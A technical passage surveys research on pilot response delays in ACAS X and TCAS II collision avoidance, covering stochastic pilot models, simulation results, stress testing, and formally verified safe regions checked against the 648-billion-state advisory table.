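Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer chose a response probability of 1/6 per second for the first advisory because it gives a mean delay of 5 seconds. For later advisories they use 1/4, which gives a mean of 3 seconds. The random pilot thus has the same average delay as the standard pilot, but individual delays vary widely. On the first advisory, about half of the random pilots start responding within 3 seconds, and about 13% still have not responded after 10.

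The late responses change the best time to alert. Take the level encounter from the first section again, with a climb RA at 1,500 ft/min, an intruder that stays level and no later advisory. The ownship avoids an NMAC if the pilot starts at least 5.6 seconds before the aircraft are horizontally close. Counting in whole seconds gives:

| Time left when the RA appears | Fixed 5-second pilot | Random pilot: probability of an NMAC |
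|---|---|---|
| 30 s | No NMAC | 1% |
| 25 s | No NMAC | 3% |
| 20 s | No NMAC | 6% |
| 15 s | No NMAC | 16% |
| 11 s | No NMAC | 33% |
| 10 s | NMAC | 40% |

For the fixed pilot, an RA with 11 seconds left is as good as one with 30. Optimising for that pilot therefore favours waiting, since the intruder may move out of the way and make the RA unnecessary. With a random pilot, delaying the RA from 15 seconds left to 11 doubles the probability of an NMAC. A later, stronger advisory would prevent some of these NMACs, but the pilot might respond late to that one too.

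The pilot model also determines when an alert stops being useful. In a simplified example by Kochenderfer and colleagues, every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, so the optimised table contains no alerts in the last five seconds before a collision. When they allow immediate responses, alerts become worthwhile closer to the collision. If both aircraft are level at nearly the same altitude, the table also delays the alert until it is clearer which will end up higher. This avoids unnecessary RAs and RAs in the wrong direction, but uses up time that a slow pilot may need.

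### When the advisory changes

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer built two models of what a descending pilot might do between receiving an RA to climb and starting to climb.

In the linear model, the pilot responds to the new RA with probability 1/4 and otherwise drops all advisories, including the one already in progress, so the aircraft's vertical rate wanders at random. In the quadratic model, the pilot also switches with probability 1/4, but otherwise continues the old manoeuvre and gets another chance to switch in the next second. The models are named for how the number of pilot states grows with the number of advisories. With six advisories, the linear model needs 13 states, one for no advisory and two for each advisory (responding or not). The quadratic model needs 49, because it pairs seven possible displays with seven possible manoeuvres (the six advisories or none in each case).

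After a reversal from a 1,500 ft/min descent, the pilot in the quadratic model descends for another three seconds on average and loses about 75 ft. The pilot in the linear model usually stops following the descent, which is less dangerous. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer show that, for two level aircraft and a pilot following a descend RA, the quadratic table reverses the RA in a wider range of situations to leave the pilot time to change direction.

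The two tables differ even more on strengthening. In the same set of states, the linear table never strengthens the descent, because a new advisory carries a three-in-four chance that a pilot who was already complying will stop. The quadratic table does strengthen it, since the pilot at worst continues the existing descent. Whether a crew ever hears "Increase descent" in this situation thus depends on what pilots are assumed to do in the second after an advisory changes. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer chose the probabilities to match the average delays in the standard response. Later researchers fitted response models to radar data.

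### Inferring the response from the vertical rate

The computer cannot observe directly whether the pilot has begun to respond. It measures the aircraft's vertical rate, which also varies when the pilot is ignoring the RA. It therefore keeps a probability for each pilot state, called a belief and written *b*, and updates it every second with Bayes' rule:

> *b*ₜ(*s*′) ∝ P(new vertical rate | old vertical rate, *s*′) × Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*ₜ₋₁(*s*)

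In this formula, *s* and *s*′ are the old and new pilot states. The sum is the pilot model's forecast, and the factor before it measures how well the forecast state fits the new vertical rate.

Suppose a level aircraft has just received a climb RA, and the forecast gives a 1/6 chance that the pilot is responding. A responding pilot should add about 8 ft/s to the vertical rate in the first second, and an unresponsive one should add nothing. Assume that the measured change scatters around either value with a standard deviation of 3 ft/s. A rise of 8 ft/s is 35 times as likely if the pilot is responding, so it raises the probability of a response from 17% to 88%. If the rate stays the same, the probability falls below 1%. If it rises by 4 ft/s, the probability remains at 17%, because that change is equally likely whether or not the pilot is responding.

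In that last case the pilot may well be complying with half the expected acceleration, but the model has no state for a weak response, so the computer has to treat it as either a full response or none.

The computer then averages the cost of each possible action over the beliefs and picks the action with the lowest average. TCAS II version 7.1 added a new reversal rule for cases where a crew does not fly as projected. This method needs no special rule for those cases, because the expected cost of keeping an RA rises as evidence accumulates that the pilot is not following it.

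Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer illustrate the method with one simulated encounter. At 19 seconds, the expected cost was 0.044 for a descend RA, 0.046 for no advisory and 0.055 for a climb, so the optimised logic issued the descend RA. Two seconds later, with the pilot not yet responding, it strengthened the advisory, which meant the crew had to take in two instructions within two seconds. The pilot began to respond three seconds after that, and the aircraft passed 441 ft apart vertically. TCAS II issued its descend RA six seconds later than the optimised logic did, and the encounter ended in an NMAC.

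### Half a million simulated encounters

To estimate average performance, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer drew half a million encounters from a model based on radar data. They compared TCAS II with three optimised tables, one for each of the two random pilot models and one for a pilot with a fixed delay, and tested each system with each kind of pilot. The figures below are NMACs per 100,000 encounters, and the last column gives the share of encounters with an advisory.

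| System | Fixed-delay pilot | Quadratic random pilot | Linear random pilot | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table for a fixed delay | 5.78 | 9.31 | 14.0 | 11.5% |
| Table for the linear model | 5.86 | 6.45 | 7.19 | 12.9% |
| Table for the quadratic model | 7.28 | 6.73 | 7.86 | 13.0% |
| TCAS II | 11.3 | 20.6 | 26.9 | 47.5% |

The table optimised for a fixed delay did well with the fixed-delay pilot, but had 61% more NMACs with the quadratic pilot and 142% more with the linear pilot. NMACs with TCAS II rose about as steeply, by 82% and 138%. The NMAC figure for the table built on the linear model stayed between 5.86 and 7.19 across the pilot models. With the fixed-delay pilot, this table did practically as well as the one designed for that pilot, but it issued advisories in 12.9% of encounters instead of 11.5%.

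The 142% increase is well outside the sampling noise, but the 61% increase is less certain, and the sample is too small to rank the linear and quadratic tables. If every encounter carried the same weight, a rate of 5.86 per 100,000 would be about 29 NMACs in the whole sample, with a standard error of nearly a fifth of that number. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer report an average standard error of 10% across all their measures, but these include alerts, which are far more common than NMACs.

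The optimised tables also rely more than TCAS II on the pilot's second response. With the linear pilot, the linear table strengthened its advisory in 4.3% of encounters, or about a third of the encounters in which it issued an advisory. TCAS II did so in 1.4% of encounters, or about 3% of those in which it alerted. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer note that a larger penalty for strengthening would reduce the rate. But with the tables as designed, the lower NMAC figures depend on pilots responding promptly to a changed instruction, at a third of a g.

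### What the random models leave out

The three pilot models in this test are similar. In each, the pilot takes an average of five seconds to respond to the first advisory, then accelerates at 0.25 g. The pilot always responds eventually and never decides to fly against an advisory. In the quadratic model, the pilot may move the wrong way after a reversal, but only by continuing to follow the previous RA.

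The pilots recorded around Boston responded in more varied ways. A random delay accounts for their slow responses but not their weak or opposite ones. The test shows that a table built on one version of a random delay still works with another version or with no randomness, but it does not show how the table performs with a crew that has decided to descend.

Holding the probability of response constant at 1/6 per second is a strong assumption. A pilot who has ignored an RA for ten seconds, perhaps because the other aircraft is in plain view and looks harmless, is presumably less likely to respond in the next second than one who has just heard it, but the model gives both the same chance. After 20 seconds, about 2% of the modelled pilots are still unresponsive. If one real pilot in ten never responds, at least 10% are still unresponsive at that point, and the computer keeps choosing advisories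 as if they will soon respond.

Kochenderfer and colleagues write that the model used to optimise ACAS X assigned some probability to a wide variety of pilot response delays. In their simulations, the system reduced the risk ratio from about 0.090 with TCAS to 0.048 and issued 40% fewer alerts. However, it issued 38% more advisories on approaches to parallel runways, because the model did not include such approaches. An optimised table can perform badly when its designers leave out flight paths or pilot behaviour that occur in practice.

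Crews on parallel approaches may already doubt an RA because they can see the other aircraft, and extra advisories could also make them less likely to respond. A model with a constant probability of response cannot represent this effect.

### A pilot who weighs the advisory

Lee and Wolpert (2011), in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters*, modelled a pilot who treats the RA as one piece of evidence among several. In interviews, pilots told them that they try to avoid a collision, prefer to stay on course, and tend to follow TCAS when they are uncertain. Lee and Wolpert combined these priorities into a utility function, a score that the pilot tries to make as high as possible:

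> *u* = α₁ log(ε + *d*) − α₂ |*v* − *a*| − α₃ |*A* − *a*|

Here *a* is the vertical rate the pilot chooses, *v* the current rate, *A* the advised rate and *d* the smallest distance between the aircraft during the encounter. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite. Lee and Wolpert gave the largest weight, α₁, to avoiding a collision and the smallest, α₃, to obeying TCAS.

A pilot in level flight might receive an RA to climb at 25 ft/s. Compared with staying level, a full climb lowers the pilot's score by 25α₂ for leaving the course and raises it by 25α₃ for obeying. Since α₂ is larger, the pilot complies only if the climb adds enough distance to make up the difference. Because the score uses the logarithm of distance, added distance counts most when the aircraft are close. Increasing *d* from 100 ft to 250 ft adds about 19 times as much to the score as increasing it from 2,000 ft to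 2,100 ft. A pilot who believes the intruder will pass 2,000 ft away may therefore ignore an RA that the same pilot would obey at 100 ft. The pilot can also respond weakly by choosing an intermediate rate, or descend after misjudging the intruder's path.

The distance also depends on the other pilot. Lee and Wolpert model this with "level-K" reasoning. A level-0 pilot picks a vertical rate from a wide distribution around the RA, a level-1 pilot picks a good reply to a level-0 pilot, and a level-2 pilot picks a good reply to a level-1 pilot. Lee and Wolpert simulated level-2 pilots who each had an imperfect view of the encounter and compared only a limited sample of manoeuvres.

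Across 1,800 encounters for each setting, the average distance at closest approach fell faster as noise increased in the pilots' own view than as it increased in the TCAS measurements. In this model, pilots therefore get more of their information from looking around and reading instruments than from the RA.

The result depends on weights that Lee and Wolpert set by hand. They also used a simplified TCAS that never strengthens or reverses an RA, and they assumed that each pilot makes a single decision and acts on it exactly five seconds later. The model therefore cannot predict how many crews will comply, but it includes an effect missing from the MDP, in which pilots are equally likely to respond whether or not the RA looks sensible from the cockpit. If Lee and Wolpert are right, unnecessary alerts do more harm than the MDP's 0.01 nuisance penalty reflects, because they also make pilots less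 willing to follow necessary ones. By the same argument, a system with far fewer alerts than TCAS II might get better compliance than the random models assume.

### Checking every state of the model

Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability of an event from every state of a finite model, without sampling encounters. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), at NASA's Ames Research Center, applied it to an early ACAS X table in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They rebuilt the table from Lincoln Laboratory's publications. The pilot in their model responds to a first advisory with probability 1/6 each second and to a later one with probability 1/5. An unresponsive pilot flies at random, as in the linear model.

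Each modeled encounter started 40 seconds before the aircraft met horizontally. From the worst starting state, the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) was 6.92 in 10,000. With pilots who always respond at once, the highest probability was 2.3 in 100 million, about 30,000 times lower. The researchers concluded that the vast majority of NMACs in the model happen because the pilot responds too late or not at all. The lower figure is a limit for comparison that training could not achieve, because no crew responds instantly every time.

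The NMACs that still occurred when pilots responded instantly required the intruder to maneuver at bad moments. In one of the most likely, the ownship is climbing fast from below and would pass safely above the intruder, but the intruder then starts to climb, which keeps the two close. Just as the computer issues a descend advisory to the ownship, the intruder's climb starts to slow, and the ownship cannot get far enough below it.

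Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also looked for split advisories, in which the computer issues an RA, cancels it and then issues another. A main cause was pilots not following the first RA. Some splits occurred even when pilots responded instantly, possibly because the system's design can penalise a direct reversal more than cancelling an RA and starting again. In a split, a real crew must abandon one manoeuvre and then respond to a new instruction with less time left.

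Model checking covers every case in the model, but the model replaces continuous heights and speeds with a grid. Over starting conditions chosen to make a collision likely, the same table gave an average NMAC probability of 4.85 in 10,000 on one grid and 2.90 in 10,000 on a much finer one. A simulation of 38.8 million runs without a grid gave about 2.5 in 10,000. The coarser grid's estimate was nearly double the simulation's, which is a large error for certification but far too small to explain the 30,000-fold effect of the pilot. Machine-checked proofs from the same years about the ACAS X tables treat the motion as continuous.

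### Searching for likely failures

Ritchie Lee, who had worked on the game-theoretic pilot, later led a study of actual ACAS X prototypes supplied by the FAA, whereas the MDP and the model checker did not run the software that would go into aircraft. The study, *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), used a learning algorithm to steer the simulated aircraft towards an NMAC.

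The algorithm controls the random numbers that determine how each aircraft flies. It replays an encounter thousands of times, receiving a reward for an NMAC and otherwise a penalty proportional to the miss distance. It also receives a higher score for likely movements than for unlikely ones, which steers the search toward the most plausible failure. The method needs no access to the software's inner workings, but it cannot prove that no failure exists.

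These tests used a simpler pilot model than the design did. Every pilot complied perfectly, 5 seconds after a first RA and 3 seconds after a later one. During the first delay, the aircraft continued on its intended path, which the search could influence. During later delays, the pilot kept following the previous RA.

With two aircraft, both carrying ACAS X, the search found an NMAC in 18 of 100 encounters. This is not an estimate of risk, because Lee and colleagues chose starting positions likely to lead to an NMAC and the algorithm then looked for one. The useful result is how the failures happened, and several depended on the delay:

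- **Crossing during the delay.** An aircraft receives an RA to climb, but the two aircraft cross in altitude before its pilot responds. The climb then starts from below the intruder and leads towards it. In one such encounter, the computer reversed the RA, but the delay in responding to the reversal left too little time.
- **Moving the wrong way first.** The pilot manoeuvres against the RA during the delay and then complies. ACAS X resolved most of these cases, and an NMAC usually required a very aggressive manoeuvre.
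- **A sudden change close in.** Two level aircraft are about to pass safely when one accelerates vertically towards the other. After the response delay, too little time remains for any advisory to work.

Most of the NMACs had more than one cause, and turns that brought the aircraft together sooner often contributed. With three aircraft, the search found NMACs in 25 of 100 encounters. Some of these were unrelated to pilot delay and occurred because each aircraft received conflicting restrictions from the other two. All three therefore got the same advisory, and following it produced no vertical separation.

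Lee and colleagues then compared a later prototype with TCAS II to find encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 paths that ended in an NMAC with ACAS X but not with TCAS II, and 39 with the reverse result. In one of the 28, an aircraft was turning and climbing at more than 80 ft/s when ACAS X issued a level-off advisory. At that rate it gains 400 ft during a five-second delay and another 400 ft while levelling off at a quarter of a g. TCAS II had issued its RAs earlier and avoided the NMAC.

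Lee and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to later alerting, which reduces unnecessary advisories. Fewer alerts may make pilots more willing to comply, but later alerts leave less time for pilots who respond slowly. The change reduced overall risk in the FAA simulations that Lee and colleagues cite. The same prototype had 17% to 54% fewer NMACs than TCAS II, depending on the set of encounters, and about half as many alerts. RTCA, the American body that sets technical standards for aviation equipment, accepted ACAS X on 20 September 2018.

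In every failure found by the stress tests, the pilots complied fully and on time. A search that also varied the delay would find near mid-air collisions (NMACs) more easily, since about one pilot in six in the 2011 design model takes 10 seconds or more to respond. Lee and colleagues left random pilot responses for future work.

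## Proofs that allow for a delayed pilot (2014 to 2017)

The FAA also paid for mathematical proofs about ACAS X. In 2013, a group at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory became the system's independent verification team (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2017, *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*). The team worked with computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University who had built KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems.

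Nobody could prove that ACAS X always prevents an NMAC, because some can't be avoided. For example, if two aircraft are about to meet head-on at the same altitude, no advisory can separate them in time. Kouskoulas and colleagues add that ACAS X had no precise list of requirements, only the informal aim of improving on TCAS in safety and alerting. The ACAS X table also has more than 29 million interpolation regions, too many to load into a prover.

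In a 2015 conference paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out the safe region for each advisory and then compared these regions with the table's advice. The proofs concern their own model of an encounter and do not use the table, so they stay valid when engineers change it. An extended paper in 2016 added more theorems and a much larger comparison.

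### A pilot who responds at once

The model is a hybrid program. Ghorbal, Jeannin and colleagues describe hybrid programs in *Hybrid Theorem Proving of Aerospace Systems* as a programming language that mixes ordinary instructions with differential equations. A hybrid program can leave choices open, such as how hard the pilot pulls, and a proof about it must then hold for every choice.

In the simplest version, the pilot responds with no delay. Let *v* be the ownship's vertical rate, v_lo the advised rate, *a* the pilot's acceleration and a_lo the smallest acceleration that counts as compliance. For climb advisories, the program repeats three steps:

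1. The computer keeps the current advisory, or picks any other whose safe region contains the current state.
2. The pilot picks any acceleration.
3. Both aircraft fly on for any length of time, as long as *v* ≥ v_lo or *a* ≥ a_lo.

The last condition defines compliance. The pilot must either have already reached the advised rate or be accelerating towards it hard enough. For descend advisories, the signs are reversed.

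To find the safe region for a climb RA, Jeannin and colleagues follow the pilot who does the least that still counts as compliance. After *t* seconds, this pilot has gained

> *vt* + a_lo *t*² / 2  until the aircraft reaches the advised rate, and
>
> v_lo *t* − (v_lo − *v*)² / 2a_lo  from then on.

Every other compliant pilot flies at or above this path. An intruder is therefore safe if it is more than 100 ft below the path whenever the aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally. No region above the path is safe, because a climb RA sets no upper limit on climb rate. A pilot who climbs much faster than advised still complies and could hit an aircraft overhead.

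The proof works by showing that an aircraft that starts inside the region stays there if its pilot complies. From any point the aircraft reaches, the lowest path it can then take stays at or above the rest of the original lowest path. The computer can change the advisory only if the new one passes its own test, so the theorem holds for any number of changes at any time.

This definition of the region refers to every future moment, which suits a proof but makes checking billions of states too slow. Jeannin and colleagues therefore also wrote explicit formulas for the boundary by tracing the edge of the puck. If the ownship is descending when it receives the climb RA, the boundary follows the puck's rear lower corner as it descends, its flat underside at the lowest point, and its front lower corner as it climbs. They used KeYmaera to prove that the two definitions agree. *Automating Geometric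 Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) later used this hand-derived region as a test case for automating such derivations.

This analysis covers head-on encounters in a vertical plane. Encounters at an angle reduce to the same problem because both aircraft fly straight. If the aircraft would pass *n* feet apart horizontally, the intruder crosses the puck along a chord, and half the chord's length, √(500² − *n*²), replaces the 500-ft radius. When *n* is 300 ft, this half-length is 400 ft.

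### Adding the delay

To model a delayed pilot, Jeannin and colleagues add a clock, *d*, which starts at δ when the computer issues an advisory and counts down. Until the clock reaches zero, the pilot doesn't have to comply and may accelerate against the advisory at up to a_d, the free acceleration. After that, the compliance condition applies as before.

The limit applies only to acceleration against the advisory, so the model also covers a pilot who responds early or accelerates hard in the advised direction during the delay.

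For a climb RA, the lowest path now has two parts. The pilot first accelerates downward at a_d for the whole delay. The aircraft then begins the minimally compliant climb from the position and descent rate it has reached. The delayed safe region, D^d, contains the intruder positions that this path avoids. KeYmaera checked the resulting theorem, which is the one stated in the first section with D^d as the safe region and an explicit condition that the pilot never accelerates against the advisory by more than a_d during the delay.

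Each new advisory resets the clock to δ. A pilot who was already climbing as instructed may therefore stop, or even push down, when the computer strengthens the climb advisory. In the linear model used to design the tables, a change of advisory can also make a complying pilot abandon the manoeuvre, but here the lapse has a time limit.

Jeannin and colleagues note that a formal proof needs an upper bound, δ, on the pilot's reaction delay, whereas the delay in the design model follows a geometric distribution, which has no upper bound. No value of δ can therefore cover all the random pilots used to optimise the tables. With δ = 5 seconds, the theorem covers the delays of about two-thirds of them, and covering 99% would take δ = 25 seconds.

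### What free acceleration costs

The level encounter can serve as the example again, with a climb RA at 1,500 ft/min, a δ of 5 seconds and an a_lo of 0.25 g.

If a_d is zero, the aircraft loses no height during the delay. Fifteen seconds after the RA, it has gained at least 211 ft, as in the first section's table.

If a_d is half a g, which the extended paper gives as the usual value, the aircraft drops about 201 ft in five seconds of pushing down and reaches a descent rate of 80 ft/s, or roughly 4,800 ft/min. The pilot then complies, but stopping the descent at a quarter of a g takes another 10 seconds and about 400 ft. Fifteen seconds after the RA, the aircraft is about 604 ft below its starting altitude, and it doesn't return to that altitude until about 41 seconds after the RA.

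Both pilots begin to comply after five seconds, at the same acceleration, but their heights at 15 seconds differ by more than 800 ft because the model allows them to fly differently before they comply.

Let *T* again be the time from the RA until the aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally. Once the ownship has reached the advised rate, its lowest possible height gain is

> v_lo (*T* − δ) − a_d δ² / 2 − (v_lo + a_d δ)² / 2a_lo

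With a_d = 0, this is the earlier height-gain formula, and each second of delay reduces the height gained by 25 ft. With free acceleration, the loss also grows with the square of the delay. The next table shows the warning time *T* that puts the lowest path 100 ft above the intruder, which is the minimum for the theorem to apply to the climb RA.

| Response delay δ | a_d = 0 | a_d = g/6 | a_d = g/3 | a_d = g/2 |
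|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.6 s | 5.6 s | 5.6 s | 5.6 s |
| 1 s | 6.6 s | 7.4 s | 8.4 s | 9.5 s |
| 3 s | 8.6 s | 12.2 s | 17.1 s | 23.2 s |
| 5 s | 10.6 s | 18.4 s | 29.7 s | 44.7 s |
| 10 s | 15.6 s | 40.1 s | 79.0 s | 132 s |

With half a g of free acceleration, the standard five-second response is not guaranteed to be safe in this encounter, even with 35 seconds of warning, the long end of the usual range. With that much warning, the longest provably safe delay is about 4.2 seconds, compared with 29 seconds when a_d is zero. With a 15-second warning, it is 1.9 seconds, compared with 9.4. If δ exceeds the time the aircraft take to pass each other, the advisory adds nothing to the proof, because the pilot never has to follow it.

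Half a g for five seconds is a violent manoeuvre in an airliner, and Jeannin and colleagues concede in the extended paper that it may be unrealistic. A smaller value is more plausible. The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen pushed down as their climb RA sounded and were descending at more than 2,000 ft/min roughly ten seconds later, an average acceleration of about 0.1 g. A free acceleration of g/6 would allow a push that strong. But the crew kept descending for most of the half-minute before the collision, and a proof with δ = 5 seconds allows only five seconds of non-compliance.

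The free acceleration thus lets the theorem cover opposite responses that are brief and gentle enough. The theorem can also cover weak responses through the choice of a_lo, because the formulas hold for any values of δ, a_d and a_lo. For example, a pilot with no free acceleration who starts after 2 seconds but pulls only 0.1 g needs 9.9 seconds of warning, slightly less than the standard pilot's 10.6. The theorem does not cover a pilot who never responds, for any values of these parameters.

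### When the computer says nothing

Most of the time, ACAS X displays "clear of conflict", which means the pilot does not need to act. This advisory can also be wrong, so the model has to test it.

When no advisory is in force, the pilot may manoeuvre freely. If a threat then develops, the computer may take up to ε seconds to issue an advisory, and the pilot may take up to δ seconds to respond. Jeannin and colleagues therefore accept "clear of conflict" only if some advisory would still be safe after a delay of δ + ε seconds. For ACAS X, which can issue an advisory every second, ε is 1 second.

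That second can add several seconds to the warning time required. In the level encounter, with δ = 5 seconds and a free acceleration of g/3, an immediate climb RA needs 29.7 seconds of warning. Staying silent for one more second is provably safe only if 37.6 seconds remain. During the extra second, the pilot may build up more downward speed, which takes further time and height to remove. With no free acceleration, the extra second adds only one second to the required warning time.

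### Advisories that a later one can correct

According to Jeannin and colleagues, the ACAS X engineers found this test too restrictive because it required every advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. ACAS X is designed to start with silence or a mild instruction such as "do not descend" when there is time to issue a stronger one later, so the engineers considered many of the reported failures false alarms.

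The extended paper therefore defines a safeable advisory as one that is safe or that a later advisory can still make safe. In the level encounter, "do not descend" isn't safe, because a pilot can comply by staying level and have an NMAC. Suppose the computer can replace it with a climb RA after one second. A pilot who responds to the climb RA at once needs another 5.6 seconds, so "do not descend" is safeable if at least 6.6 seconds remain. If the pilot takes three seconds to respond to the climb RA, at least 9.6 seconds must remain.

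Correcting an advisory may mean reversing it. Climbing harder than advised never breaks the first theorem, but a pilot who has climbed very hard for a few seconds is poorly placed to obey a reversal. The model therefore also limits how strongly a complying pilot may respond, typically to an acceleration of half a g and a vertical speed of 10,000 ft/min.

After the first advisory has been in force for a set time, the ownship must lie between the lowest and highest paths that these limits permit. Jeannin and colleagues check whether the strongest available climb from the bottom of that range, or the strongest available descent from the top, would clear the intruder. The first advisory is safeable if at least one of these would and the ownship also avoids an NMAC while still following that advisory.

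KeYmaera checked this theorem as well, but its model has no countdown clock, so the pilot complies immediately with both the first advisory and the correction. The extended paper nevertheless tests safeable advisories against pilots who take up to five seconds to respond. Jeannin and colleagues give no theorem for that combination, although the delayed theorem suggests how to build one. The published proofs therefore support the delayed results for safe advisories more firmly than those for safeable ones, even though a slow pilot does the most harm when a correction comes late in an encounter.

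### 648 billion states

The researchers first compared the theorem with run 12 of the ACAS X table, from July 2014. They looked only at head-on encounters with no advisory yet in force, and assumed that the pilot responded immediately. The table's choice failed the test in 44,306 of 4,461,600 states, or about 1%. A different advisory would have passed in 32,782 of these, and no advisory would have passed in the other 11,524.

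Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, then checked all 648,591,384,375 states stored in the table for run 13. They call a state a counterexample if the table's advisory fails the test and another available advisory passes it. If no advisory passes, the state is unresolvable. They found 15.6 billion counterexamples (2.4% of the table) for a pilot who responds immediately, and 15.2 billion (2.3%) for a pilot who takes three seconds, with a free acceleration of g/3.

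Both percentages may be too low. In the extended paper, where the counts are nearly the same, Jeannin and colleagues say they ran this check only on the roughly 196 billion states that follow "clear of conflict". If the earlier check had the same restriction, about 8% of the states it examined were counterexamples.

The extended paper tests 16 combinations of delay and acceleration. The tests took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. The safeable test pairs each response delay with the time at which the pilot starts to follow the corrected advisory: 0 and 1 seconds, 1 and 2, 3 and 5, and 5 and 7. The free acceleration takes four values, from almost zero to g/2. The table gives the results for the two extremes, in billions of states.

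| Free acceleration | Response delay | Safe test: counterexamples | Safe test: unresolvable | Safeable test: counterexamples | Safeable test: unresolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost zero | 0 s | 15.38 | 10.42 | 0.266 | 11.03 |
| Almost zero | 1 s | 15.05 | 10.64 | 0.100 | 11.27 |
| Almost zero | 3 s | 14.85 | 10.84 | 0.039 | 11.51 |
| Almost zero | 5 s | 14.79 | 10.96 | 0.032 | 11.64 |
| g/2 | 0 s | 15.45 | 10.42 | 0.399 | 11.03 |
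| g/2 | 1 s | 15.01 | 11.04 | 0.164 | 11.71 |
| g/2 | 3 s | 15.18 | 12.13 | 0.669 | 12.86 |
| g/2 | 5 s | 15.33 | 13.46 | 0.899 | 14.23 |

Counting later corrections removes more than 90% of the counterexamples, because in most of the states that failed the first test ACAS X could issue a stronger advisory in time. This supports the engineers' objection. Even the largest safeable count is only about 0.14% of the table, though that is still nearly 900 million states.

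Some of the counts fall as the pilot gets slower because a state counts as a counterexample only if a safe alternative exists, and longer delays remove alternatives. Suppose 20 seconds remain in the level encounter, the table issues "do not descend", and the free acceleration is g/2. With a one-second delay, a climb RA needs 9.5 seconds and would have been provably safe, so the state is a counterexample to the safe test. With a three-second delay, the climb needs 23.2 seconds and no advisory passes. The state then moves to the unresolvable column, although the table's advice is the same and the danger is greater.

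The sum of counterexamples and unresolvable states is a better measure of the effect of delay. In the safe test with g/2, this total rises from 25.9 billion with no delay to 28.8 billion at five seconds. With almost no free acceleration, it stays between 25.7 and 25.8 billion. So the delay alone has little effect on the number of states without a proof, and most of the increase comes from what the pilot might do during the delay.

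The safeable counts fall steadily only when the free acceleration is close to zero. At g/2, they increase more than fivefold between one and five seconds. In those added states, the table's choice leaves no provably safe correction for a slow and erratic pilot, but a different first advisory would have left one.

### Three encounters from the table

The counts say nothing about how serious each failure is. A few of the published counterexamples give an idea of the range.

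In the first, the intruder is 600 ft above the ownship and descending at 1,500 ft/min, while the ownship is climbing at 1,980 ft/min. They are 20 seconds from meeting horizontally. If neither aircraft changes course, the ownship passes about 560 ft above the intruder. But the table issues "do not climb". If the pilot obeys at once, the ownship levels off after gaining about 68 ft, and the intruder is about 32 ft above it when they meet.

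In this encounter, a pilot who keeps climbing for six seconds before levelling off stays just outside the NMAC volume, provided that no further advisory arrives, while a pilot who takes the standard five seconds enters it. The advisory is at fault, and complying with it promptly makes the outcome worse. The ACAS X team had found the same problem by simulation and was correcting it. Jeannin and colleagues traced much of the cause of a similar counterexample to the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally.

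In the second encounter, the advisory cannot be corrected in time. Both aircraft are descending, the ownship at 2,000 ft/min and the intruder, 300 ft higher, at 3,000 ft/min. They close horizontally at only 90 ft/s, so they stay within NMAC range for about seven seconds. The table's advisory is for the ownship to maintain its descent. The pilot takes five seconds to respond and will follow any new advisory from the seventh second. By then, even the strongest descend advisory, 2,500 ft/min, is too slow to escape the intruder, and it is too late for a reversal. Jeannin and colleagues found that an initial "do not descend" or climb RA would have been safeable.

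Other counterexamples are marginal. In one, the table issues no advisory for one second while an intruder descends from 1,000 ft above. If the ownship climbs during that second and the pilot then responds immediately to a descend RA, the intruder enters the back edge of the puck, 99.84 ft away vertically and 484 ft horizontally. This is an NMAC by about two inches, but the total counts it the same as a direct hit.

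### What the comparison leaves unproved

A state that passes the tests is safe under the model's assumptions, but the tests are cautious by design, so a state that fails may also be safe. For example, the safeable test applies the same correction, either the strongest climb or the strongest descent, to every way the pilot might fly the first advisory. In flight, ACAS X can choose between the two after observing what the pilot has done. The billions of failing states are therefore an upper estimate of how many states are dangerous in the model.

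But the model also leaves out dangers. It assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at a constant vertical rate, an assumption that Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) call "rigid" in later work on manoeuvring intruders. It also assumes that the ownship cannot turn and that the computer has the exact position and speed of both aircraft. The comparison covers only the stored table, not the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight for nearby ground or a second equipped aircraft.

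The gaps between stored states are another problem. In flight, the aircraft is almost never exactly at one of the 648 billion points, so the computer interpolates the scores of the points around it. An advisory can win between two points without winning at either. Suppose that, with higher scores better, three advisories score as follows:

| Advisory | At one point | Halfway | At the next point |
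|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Do not descend | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Descend | 0 | 5 | 10 |

A check of the two stored points would test "climb" and "descend" but miss "do not descend", which the pilot hears in between. If every surrounding point has the same best advisory, interpolation cannot produce a different one, and Jeannin and colleagues say checking those points is then enough. Where the points have different best advisories, they proposed searching for overlaps between the area where an advisory is best and the area where it is unsafe, but they had not yet done so.

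They also discussed putting the safe regions into ACAS X. Engineers could add a prohibitive cost for provably unsafe advisories when they optimise the table, or include the regions among the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight. They could also add a monitor that replaces an unsafe advisory with a safe one before the pilot hears it. The monitor would give the strongest guarantee, because its theorem would apply to whatever ACAS X announces, including advisories between table points. It would still need values for δ and a_d. Cautious values would leave the monitor with no safe advisory in many ordinary encounters, as the level example shows, but with less cautious values the guarantee would cover fewer pilots.

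### Letting both pilots manoeuvre

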